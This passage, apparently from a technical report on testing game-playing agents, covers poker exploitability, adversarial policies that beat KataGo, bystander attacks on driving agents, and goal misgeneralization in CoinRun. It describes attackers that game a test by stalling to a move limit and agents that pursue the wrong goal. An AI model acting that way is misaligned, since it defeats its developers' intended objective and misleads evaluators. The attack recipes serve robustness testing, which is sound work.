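Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including Slumbot and Act1, which placed second and third in 2016. Slumbot lost to the winner by an average of only 12 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets. The table gives the programs' losses to local best response in thousandths of a big blind per hand, a scale on which folding every hand would lose 750.

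| Program | Local best response only folds or calls | 56 bet sizes from the first round | 56 bet sizes from the third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,429 | 3,302 |

Against its toughest opponent, every program would lose more than four times as much as it would by folding every hand, even after allowing for luck in the cards.

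The programs probably did so well in competition because they shared a design. The leading entries all solved a simplified version of poker, which grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes, and then translated the solution back to the real game. Lisý and Bowling traced most of the losses to the grouping of hands. Programs with the same kind of weakness are unlikely to expose it when they play each other.

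The last two columns also show how much a lower bound depends on the settings the researcher chooses for the search. Slumbot's measured loss rises from 763 to 3,763 when local best response can't bet until the third round. The method is greedy, so without that restriction it makes large bets before it has much information about the opposing hand. If Lisý and Bowling had tried only the first setting, Slumbot would have looked about as exploitable as a player who always folds.

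### Learning the best response

Local best response relies on a rule of thumb specific to poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced that rule with reinforcement learning, which works for almost any two-player zero-sum game. The tester freezes the agent's policy and trains an opponent to score as highly as possible against it.

In Leduc, the learned opponent found 93% of the trained agent's true exploitability. In a version of no-limit hold'em with few bet sizes, Timbers and colleagues compared the learned opponent with local best response on simple strategies whose exploitability is known. Local best response found 99% of the true figure against a player who always calls, while the learned opponent found 69%. Against a player who acts at random, local best response found 65% and the learned opponent 99%. Neither method did better against both players, so it makes sense to run both and report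 the larger result.

A failed search is particularly hard to interpret. In chess, the learned opponent beat an early version of the agent but none of the later ones. Timbers and colleagues believe that the opponent never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. The agent was not a top player, since it could beat level 5 of the chess program Stockfish but nothing stronger.

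Some failures are easy to detect because a best response must do at least as well as the policy it replaces, which it could always copy. *NashDreamer* (2026) uses this as a check and marks one result where the learned opponent fell short, which meant that its training budget was too small. It also trains ten opponents from different random starts and takes the worst result for the agent, which gives a tighter bound than averaging the ten.

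The search should also test the version of the agent that users will run. Some agents do extra calculation before each move, and *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) found that one such method seemed to make strong policies slightly more exploitable in two small games, probably because computing time was limited and the calculation was noisy.

### Comparing training methods by exact exploitability

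Researchers had computed exact best responses for limit hold'em by 2011, but software that does this is hard to write, and little of it was publicly available for large games. Studies of training methods therefore mostly reported exact exploitability for toy games such as Leduc, which has just 936 information states (an information state is everything a player knows when choosing an action). Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, wrote software that computes exact exploitability for five much larger games, usually in 30 to 90 seconds per evaluation.

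| Game | States | Information states | Value to the first player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice, two five-sided dice each | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.02 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.67 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.55 |
| Dark hex, 3 × 3 | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.00 |
| Abrupt dark hex, 3 × 3 | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.38 |

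In the phantom and dark games, players can't see each other's moves. In the abrupt versions, a player who tries to use an occupied cell loses the turn.

Rudolph and colleagues compared seven training methods. Three were general-purpose policy gradient methods (PPO, PPG and MMD), which work much like the method used to train the drone pursuers. Most of the others came from game theory, including PSRO, which builds a pool of policies by repeatedly training a best response to a mixture of the earlier ones. The team tried 50 settings of each method on each game, then retrained the best five settings with ten new random seeds, for 7,000 runs in all.

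The general-purpose methods did best and performed about equally well. PSRO did badly in most of the games, even though the procedure it is based on is guaranteed in theory to eventually reach zero exploitability. In the four board games, its median exploitability across the settings was at least 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. The guarantee assumes exact best responses and as many rounds as needed, neither of which is possible with a real training budget. Evaluators therefore still need to measure the agent, even when a developer describes a theoretically sound training method.

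Even the better methods were far from perfect play. MMD's approximate exploitability was about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt dark hex. An exploitability of 0.20 is equivalent to an opponent winning 60% of games and losing 40%. Conventional solvers, which store a separate entry for every information state, reached about 0.001 or less.

Policy gradient methods usually include a bonus for keeping the policy random, and the weight of this bonus had an especially large effect. Rudolph and colleagues got the best average results with weights between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. An agent trained with those defaults may be too predictable, and a win rate against fixed opponents wouldn't necessarily reveal it.

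Rudolph and colleagues don't claim to have settled which methods are best. Four of their five games are similar, they tested only one version of each game-theoretic approach, and they stopped training after 10 million steps. Later work suggests that the general-purpose methods don't always perform equally well. In a takeover auction with about 6,655 states, *Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?* (2026) reports an exploitability of 0.0007 for PPG, 0.031 for PPO and about 0.37 for a simpler policy gradient method.

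In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Farina (2026) changed how PPO estimates the benefit of each action, so that random choices later in the game add less noise. In mid-sized games, this cut exact exploitability by more than 15% compared with carefully tuned alternatives. For no-limit hold'em, they had to use head-to-head play instead, and reported a positive result against Slumbot. But the 2016 version of Slumbot lost almost four big blinds a hand to local best response, so beating Slumbot is weak evidence that the new agent is hard to exploit.

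### A guarantee about the modelled game alone

An exploitability of zero is the strongest guarantee a tester can get, because it covers even opponents nobody has thought of. But it holds only for the rules, observations, actions and scoring of the game used to calculate it.

A change in scoring can break the guarantee, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose a win with rock now earns 2 points instead of 1, and the loser loses 2. Choosing evenly at random had an exploitability of 0 under the old scoring, but an opponent who always plays rock now averages (0 − 1 + 2)/3, or 0.33 points a round, against it. That makes it more exploitable than the player who favours rock, whose exploitability is 0.25 under both scoring rules.

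Lisý and Bowling saw the same thing happen when they changed the available actions. They tested a poker program that didn't group hands together but was trained on a game with only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot or bet everything. A full best response could win only 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand from it within that game. Local best response lost 536 when limited to the same actions, but won 2,403 when it could use other bet sizes, which are legal in real poker. The program had to treat each unfamiliar bet as the nearest one in its training game, and this translation was easy to exploit.

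If the game model is small enough, the tester can make a change from the difference list and recompute the frozen policy's exploitability. For larger games, the tester has to restart the search for a best response, since an opponent trained under the old rules may fail to exploit the new ones.

Some harms don't appear in a zero-sum score. If a dogfighting game scores a collision as a draw and neither side starts with an advantage, the value of the game is zero. An agent that managed to ram its opponent in every fight would then have an exploitability of zero.

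## Searching for opponents that beat a winning agent

An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to beat one particular agent, whether or not it plays the game well. Its win rate against that agent is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. Researchers have searched most thoroughly for opponents that beat KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. They found some that beat it in nearly every game but lose to beginners.

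### How the search works

1. Freeze the agent, in the version and with the settings that users will run.
2. Decide what the attacker may know and how many games it may play. It might see the agent's internal numbers, run a copy of the agent on situations of its choice, or only watch the agent play.
3. Train an opponent against the frozen agent, with no reward except for beating it.
4. Watch the games that the opponent wins, and set aside wins that depend on software bugs or on rules that don't apply in the intended use.
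5. Repeat the training from new starting points, because a single run may get stuck or keep finding the same weakness.
6. Retrain the agent against the opponents that beat it, then attack the new version.

The fourth step is necessary because a learning attacker will exploit a flaw in the test as readily as a flaw in the agent. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker on KataGo that learned to drag games out to the 900-move limit, when the software scored the board as it stood. This could have rewarded the attacker for stalling in positions it would have gone on to lose. At one point, 59% of training games reached the limit. Counting these games as losses for the attacker reduced the share to 22%, and penalizing them more than any ordinary loss reduced it to zero.

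### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo's neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program improves on the network's choices by looking ahead. Its users measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that without search KataGo plays like a weak professional, and that it is superhuman above about 128 visits.

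The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position, but could not see its weights, the learned numbers inside the network. During a game, it could only place stones or pass, like any player. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies and its own network to choose its own moves. An ordinary self-play program assumes that its opponent plays as it does, which would have been a mistake here. The attacker also learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it.

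The attacker started as a random network with about a million weights, compared with KataGo's 47 million. Such a player would lose every game to a strong opponent and learn little, as probably happened in the chess search by Timbers and colleagues. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained the attacker against early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever the attacker won more than half its games, they moved it on to a stronger version, and they later gave KataGo more and more search. They could do this because KataGo's developers had published versions from its whole training history, which a military developer would not do.

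Training the first successful attacker took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It took one corner of the board and left stray stones in the areas that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, the attacker passed too, and the game ended. Under the computer rules used, the stray stones prevented KataGo from counting those areas as its own.

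KataGo's losses were a real failure in the training game, although some people thought it had played like a sensible human, since human players would agree to remove such hopeless stones before counting. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these computer rules and that they had switched off its options for human-style play. KataGo's own predictions support them. After its last move, its network predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by 86. But a tester whose intended use followed human rules would be right to set these losses aside, since the stray stones would be removed.

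Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. But the fix created a new weakness. In some standoffs, whoever moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. Another attacker learned to set up these standoffs against the modified KataGo, which couldn't pass in them.

### Capturing a ring of stones

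Training against the version with restricted passing produced a second attacker that doesn't use the passing trick. Early in the game, it places a small group of stones that looks lost. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring. Over roughly the next hundred moves, the attacker slowly encloses the ring from outside while KataGo plays elsewhere. The attacker then fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures it, which decides the game.

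KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, which even someone who had played for a few months might see. But its network typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that such programs struggle to judge groups that loop round and connect to themselves.

The attacker won most games even when KataGo searched far more than it needs to beat any human:

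| KataGo's search per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restricted passing | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | Restricted passing | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | Original | 50 | 72% |

With 10 million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, while the attacker used only 600. More search helps KataGo, but not enough to make it safe from the attack. Wang and colleagues took five games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, went back to the last position in each where it could still have won, and gave it a billion visits. It chose a losing move all five times.

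Training the ring attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the estimated compute used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6%, already won 94% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move.

Rings of this kind are very rare in normal play, and professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019 without anyone exploiting the weakness, as far as Wang and colleagues know. The weakness hardly matters to someone who wants a practice partner. But an opponent with a reason to win can create a ring on purpose, and the agent's record against ordinary players can't be used to estimate how often that will happen. The weakness probably exists because self-play seldom produced rings, so training seldom corrected KataGo's mistakes about them.

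The attacker is a very weak Go player. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It earned a beginner's rank over more than 2,300 games on a public server. It therefore didn't beat KataGo through greater general skill, as a program with more training might have.

### Whether people would make the same mistake

Comparing KataGo's worst games with a professional's usual ones is unfair. People have blind spots too, but nobody has trained an opponent to find them by playing a million games against one professional who never learns from a loss.

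Tseng and colleagues propose a fairer comparison. An observer who knows everything picks a moment in a game the agent lost and hands control to a person of ordinary skill, without revealing what happens next. If the person would consistently and intentionally do much better than the agent, the agent has a weakness that people don't share. KataGo fails this test badly, because an amateur would find a correct defence to the ring attack almost every time.

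The test doesn't show that a human supervisor would have prevented those losses. A supervisor would have had to notice the danger unaided, while the program reported a 99% chance of winning.

### Attackers with less access

A real opponent is unlikely to have a copy of the agent to practise against for a million games. Evidence is mixed on how much this protects the agent. Wang and colleagues played their attacker, unchanged, against two other superhuman programs, and it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Any wins are remarkable for a player of beginner's strength, but an enemy would have little use for an attacker that loses about 95% of its games.

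People carried the attack over far more successfully. An expert player on the team studied the attacker's games and learned to set up the ring by hand. Playing normally on a public server, the expert won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available there, a customised KataGo run by someone else. The expert also won after giving that program nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat virtually anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs, including FineArt and Sai.

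None of these players needed access to the programs' networks or many practice games, but they used a weakness that a computer had found by playing about a million games against a copy of KataGo. Restricting access therefore protects an agent only as long as the enemy has nothing similar to practise on. If several countries train air-combat agents by the same published methods, one of them could look for weaknesses in its own agent and try them against the others' agents.

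It makes sense for a tester to search with broad access to the agent first, then measure how well the resulting attacks work for an attacker with less access. Starting with restricted access takes fewer resources, but if the search finds nothing, the tester won't know whether the agent is strong or the attacker lacked information.

### Three defences and the attacks that followed

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions containing rings to start 0.08% of its self-play games. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against the new network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it then won 47% of games against the new network using 4,096 visits.

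Tseng and colleagues then tested newer versions of this defence and two defences of their own by training new attackers against each one. The last column gives the attacker's total computing, including that of any earlier attacker it was built on, as a share of what the defended program used.

| Defence | Kind of attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
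| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
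| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| A different type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones where it needs to capture one back, but the capture would repeat an earlier board position, which Go forbids. KataGo's developers added positions from both December 2023 attacks to its training in February 2024. By May, the gift attacker's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero and the ring attacker's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then used 293 GPU-days to adapt an older attacker, which learned to make a bigger, oblong ring and won 75% of its games.

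The second defence repeated this exchange for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the new KataGo. Given at least 16 visits, each version usually beat every attacker it had trained against, but the next attacker often found another way to win. The defence also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play, as the original KataGo beat the final version in 66% of games without using any special attack.

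Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days and training the defenders took 282. Stopping a known attack takes comparatively little compute, so most of a programme's budget for this work will go on finding new ones.

The third defence was meant to remove a possible cause of the weakness, KataGo's convolutional network. This type of network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, so it might have trouble following a ring all the way round. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, the program played about as well as the best humans, but it was still vulnerable to rings. The original attacker, without further training, won 2.5% of games against the new program playing with 512 visits. These results help rule out the convolutional network as the explanation.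 The 467% in the table is high because the new program had trained for only 563 GPU-days, far less than KataGo, so the figure is no guide to how much compute an attack needs.

Human players see all the ring attacks as the same trick with the same remedy. KataGo learned to handle each variant it had encountered without learning what they had in common. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused this, because an agent that only plays itself never encounters an opponent that judges rings correctly.

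Rings kept appearing partly because the team started most of the new attackers as copies of older ring attackers. Two began from an early version that had not yet discovered rings. One of these found the gift attack, but the other found rings on its own. The weakness to rings therefore seems easy to find, though it may not be the only serious one.

The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger networks that KataGo's developers had just begun to release, so their results don't show whether the current program would lose. They suggest other defences, including training against a wide population of opponents and updating the agent while attackers are still learning to beat it, but did not test them.

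### Attackers who stay out of the fight

A deployed agent will often share its surroundings with people and machines that are not its opponents. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated bystanders to make an agent fail in small StarCraft II battles and in a driving simulator. The bystanders took no part in the agent's task, had no control over the rest of the simulation and saw only part of what was happening.

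The usual reward for an attacker is the opposite of the victim's score, but a bystander cannot know that score. Peng and colleagues instead rewarded two visible signs of failure: damage to the victim and delay in its task. A second network estimated the reward from the bystanders' sequence of observations.

The attack reduced the victims' win rate by 87% to 96% in four StarCraft scenarios, by 80% on a simulated highway and by 40% at a simulated intersection. It worked better with more bystanders and on harder tasks. In the driving case, an attacker would need only ordinary cars and permission to use the road. Peng and colleagues give the example of a company that wants a competitor's self-driving cars to crash.

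A car moving at random on a highway will also cause accidents, so part of such a drop may not be due to the attackers' skill. A tester can check this by running the same scenario with the same number of bystanders moving at random. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) makes a similar comparison for another kind of interference. Its attacker removes some of an agent's available actions in small poker games, much as a mechanical fault might disable some of an aircraft's controls. For comparison, the paper also tests removing actions at random in the same number of situations.

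In one version of Leduc poker, the learned attack lowered a self-play agent's average score from −0.06 to −1.9. The defences tried in *When Actions Disappear* did not clearly solve the problem. In one comparison, the average score under attack was −2.45 with standard training, −1.82 with the best defence and −2.64 with another defence, and the margins of error overlapped.

### Letting many people play

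Training an attacker takes a lot of compute. Samvelyan describes a search called MADRID that takes less. It trains nothing and looks for difficult game situations instead of difficult opponents. Inviting the public to play against the agent also takes little compute.

OpenAI searched for opponents that could beat its Dota 2 agents, OpenAI Five, over four days in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. It lost 42 games, to 29 teams.

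That is a large and varied set of human opponents, and no small group of testers could have played as many games. But the average team played only two or three times, which is hardly enough to study an opponent, so the 99.4% mostly measures how the agents did against newcomers. The 29 winning teams won 42 games between them, so some must have won more than once. If a team could win repeatedly by the same method, its games would matter more to a tester than the other 7,000.

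Public play can miss an agent's weaknesses. Thousands of strong players used KataGo for years without finding the ring attack, probably because they were trying to play good Go. Once the attack was known, players online found new variants, which the developers added to KataGo's training. People seem better at building on a known weakness than at discovering one that requires apparently bad play. Testers can make a public trial more useful by offering a prize for beating the agent repeatedly, letting people play as often as they like, and publishing every win so others can build on it.

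### What a failed search proves

A failed search may only mean that the attacker was too weak. Tseng and colleagues trained two attackers against the nine-round defence that stopped improving and won only 4% and 5% of games at 4,096 visits. From these two alone, they could have reported that the defence nearly worked. But the attacker from the ninth round won 59% at the same setting. None of the three had trained against more than 512 visits. The successful one used more computing and started from a different point, and the team couldn't say which difference mattered.

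A tester also cannot safely stop when progress slows. The original ring attacker improved little for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked even against deep search. In *When Actions Disappear*, the Leduc agent's score under attack was −0.5 after five rounds of attacker training and −1.9 after 25, so stopping at five would have missed most of the damage.

How much we can learn from a failed search therefore depends on how much computing it used. Tseng and colleagues define an agent's robustness as the least computing needed to train an opponent that wins a given share of games, when the opponent may use no more computing per move than the agent does. A search can only put an upper limit on this figure. For a win rate of 50%, the figure can't exceed the computing used to train the agent itself, because an identical agent would win half the games. After 750 GPU-days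 of training, an attacker built by Wang and colleagues won 64.6% of games at 4,096 visits, so the figure for that version of KataGo is at most 4.7% of the computing used to train it.

Percentages like this need care, because they depend on an estimate of what the agent cost. Wang and colleagues put their finished ring attacker at 14% of KataGo's computing, while Tseng and colleagues put the same attacker at 10%, because they had a higher estimate for KataGo. A report should give the GPU-days as well. For the attack on the May 2024 network, the main entries would be:

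| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Access | Can run KataGo's network on any position, but can't see its weights |
| Starting point | An attacker trained against the May 2023 network |
| New training | 293 GPU-days |
| Total, with earlier attackers | 3,671 GPU-days, or 9% of KataGo's |
| KataGo's search during training | 16 visits at first, doubling in stages |
| Result | Won 75% at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536 |
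| Reason for stopping | Games against deeper search were becoming too expensive, and the win rate had not levelled off |

For agents outside board games, the table should also include the number of games played against the agent, because a real enemy may get only a few. The tester should list every run that failed to find an opponent that beats the agent, and where that run started. Ten failed runs from different starting points are better evidence than one long run, although an eleventh might still find such an opponent.

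The record also needs to name the exact version of the agent. Wang and colleagues found that as the passing attacker kept training against the latest KataGo, its win rate against an older, weaker version fell to about 22%. Different versions have different weaknesses, so a search that finds no winning opponent against one version is not good evidence about an updated one.

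## Testing the agent when rules and surroundings change

The rules and surroundings will be different when an agent is used outside its training game, and testing it against opponents trained to beat it doesn't cover those differences. A tester therefore also has to run the frozen policy in changed versions of the game. The easiest changes to start with are new examples of things that already varied in training, such as level layouts. The tester can then search for the situations the agent handles worst, and finally make changes that the agent's developer has never seen.

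### New levels from the same generator

Researchers used to train and test most game-playing agents on the same levels, so an agent could score well by memorizing them. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) kept some levels out of training and used them for testing, as other branches of machine learning do with their data. They wrote a video game called CoinRun for this purpose. A character starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin, the only reward, at the far right without touching any obstacles.

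A program builds each level from a numeric seed, so there are about four billion possible levels. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply, for 256 million time steps each. They then tested the agents, without further training, on new levels from the same program. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by two types of network.

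| Training levels | Shallow network, training levels | Shallow network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The agents trained on 100 levels had the best training scores and the worst scores on new levels. The deeper network needed about 4,000 levels to bring the gap between these scores below two percentage points, and the shallow one needed 16,000. In a maze game from the same study, the gap was still almost 12 points after training on 16,000 mazes and closed only at about 128,000.

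Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to Procgen, a set of 16 games. Agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and on new ones. In some games, the gap was small only because the agents also did badly on the training levels, so a tester should always report both scores.

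Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on levels that always came in the same order, roughly as in older video games. The agents learned to get through the first several levels, and their training scores rose as if they were learning the game. When the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that helped on other levels. A combat simulation with a dozen scripted missions could easily produce the same misleading scores.

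### The coin that moved

In a test like this, the same generator makes the training levels and the new levels, so anything it holds constant in training is also constant in the test. For example, CoinRun always puts the coin at the far right, so an agent that has learned to run right will score as well as one that has learned to fetch the coin, no matter how many new levels the tester tries.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on the usual levels and then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it generally ran straight past the coin. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skill in a new setting but pursues something other than the intended goal. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.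 They argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skill to bring about much worse outcomes than an incompetent one would reach by accident.

The agent might have been heading for the wall rather than simply running right, because the coin had always stood next to a wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Training had also produced a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and adding a coin made no noticeable difference to them. Someone inferring the agent's goal from the critic would therefore have wrongly expected the agent to stop at the wall.

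An agent can also learn to pursue something that is only a means to the intended goal. In another game tested by Langosco and colleagues, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. During training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the ratio was reversed, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. A developer could cause the same fault in an agent trained on a military simulation by always making one resource scarce.

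Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test, which compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | goal) × prior(goal)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | fixed rule) × prior(fixed rule)

The first sum runs over many possible goals and gives the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing one of them. The second gives the probability of the path if the agent is following a fixed rule with no goal. If the agent earns little reward but the first explanation fits better, it has misgeneralized its goal. In a test on a small grid, one policy went to the goal's old position, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorized its moves and got stuck when the starting point changed.

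The sums quickly become impossible to compute in larger games, and Langosco and colleagues say the method doesn't naturally fit systems with several agents. A tester of a combat agent will need a cruder method, such as listing plausible wrong goals and designing trials in which each would lead the agent to a different place, as the permeable wall did.

### What later work found

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and got the same result. It also found that developers can easily prevent the fault if they know about it. When the coins in training were spread over the rightmost 20% of the level, the agent learned to fetch them from anywhere. Langosco and colleagues had earlier seen a large improvement when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins.

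The raw score in such a test can mislead, because an agent can achieve the intended goal by luck while pursuing another. Any test of this kind therefore needs a baseline for how often that happens. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports an agent that got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, used to show how often an agent gets the coin merely in passing, got it in 55.50%. The 3.63-point difference could simply reflect better skill at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent gets the coin in passing by making the coin invisible to it.

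*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why ordinary training can leave the fault in place. Suppose the coin is at the right-hand end in 99% of levels. A policy that always runs right collects an average of 0.99 coins per level and a perfect policy collects 1, so training that gets within 1% of the best average may stop there. The paper instead proposes minimizing regret in the worst level, where regret is how much better the best possible policy would have done. Always running right has a regret of one coin in a level where the coin is elsewhere, however rare such levels are. The paper proves that a policy trained to this standard can't misgeneralize its goal in the setting it studies. In its experiments, existing regret-based methods did better than random variation of the levels, but didn't always find such a policy. They also can't help with coin positions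 that the level generator never produces.

Another approach is to read the policy instead of testing it. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as decision trees, and uses one to detect goal misgeneralization in a small grid where the goal had always been in the top right corner during training. This should work well for a policy small enough to read, but the agents that have beaten expert pilots and Go players are neural networks that nobody can read this way.

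Ideally, a developer would predict the learned goal from the training plan. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this problem using agents from more than 100 training procedures, each tested in over 250 changed environments. According to the paper, researchers still know fairly little about how a sequence of training stages shapes an agent's behaviour in new settings. For now, testers have to change the environment, for example by moving the coin, to find out which goal the agent learned.

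### Searching for bad starting positions

Moving the coin was a good guess, but most games have too many features to vary one by one. The method MADRID searches for situations in which the agent does much worse than it could have. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) used it on TiZero, the strongest available agent for simulated 11-a-side football, which had trained for 45 days.

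A search for starting positions that TiZero loses would mostly return hopeless ones, such as an opponent with the ball in front of an open goal. The search therefore looks for high regret:

regret(start) = V(best policy; start) − V(agent; start)

V is the average result from that start against the same opponent, another copy of TiZero. A goal scored counts as 1, a goal conceded as −1 and no goal as 0. If even the best policy would lose from a position, the regret is zero. Nobody knows the best policy, so Samvelyan and colleagues used 51 reference policies instead (48 earlier versions of TiZero and three scripted bots). These may all be worse than the best policy, so the estimated regret is a lower bound on the true regret.

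The search works as follows:

1. Divide the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball starts, and keep a slot in each cell for every reference policy.
2. Fill some of the slots with random positions of the players and the ball.
3. Pick a stored position and shift everything in it slightly at random.
4. Play from the new position with the reference policy against TiZero, and again with TiZero against itself. Repeat this four times and average the regret. Each game lasts 128 steps, compared with 3,000 in a full match.
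5. Store the new position if its regret is higher than that of the position already in the slot, then return to step 3.

Suppose the reference policy scores in three of its four games and the fourth is goalless, so its V is 0.75. From the same position, TiZero concedes once and its other three games are goalless, so its V is −0.25. The regret is the difference between the two values, which is 1. The slots stop the search from returning hundreds of versions of one mistake.

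From random positions, TiZero did slightly better than the reference policies. But in about 90% of the positions that the search found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero, and the reference policies scored against TiZero in about 70% of them. In the recordings, TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot from narrow angles and sometimes kicked the ball into its own goal for no apparent reason. Its players always sprinted, and three of its defenders failed to stop an opponent who ran slowly past them with the ball. A developer can act on a list of mistakes like this much more easily than on a lower win rate.

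The percentages don't measure how often TiZero errs in a normal match, because the search kept only the worst positions it found. Luck also inflates the regret. Suppose two policies are equally good from some position, but by chance the reference policy does one goal better in 20% of repetitions. It will do so in all four repetitions about once in 625 tries, and a search that tries thousands of positions will store several of these flukes. Before reporting the final list, the tester should replay its positions with new random numbers and discard any that could never arise in the intended use.

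A cell with low regret isn't necessarily safe either. Almost all the reference policies came from TiZero's own training, so they may share its weaknesses, just as successive versions of KataGo shared a weakness involving rings of stones. It would be better to include some policies from other developers.

### What a testing tool automates

Testers have usually had to write new software for each agent and game. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool that provides much of this software. Most simulators for training agents have one command that starts a new round and another that advances it by a step. Gimitest wraps both commands, so it can change the starting conditions when a round begins and the physics or observations when it advances, without altering the agent. It also logs what happened.

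The user chooses the method. In a search-based test, the tool looks for starting conditions that make the agent fail, much as MADRID does. An adversarial test feeds the agent misleading observations. A metamorphic test is useful when nobody knows the exact right action, but people know how it should change when conditions change. For example, a simulated spacecraft should use more thrust to land if gravity is stronger. If the agent breaks such a rule, something is wrong, but following the rule is only weak evidence that the agent works correctly.

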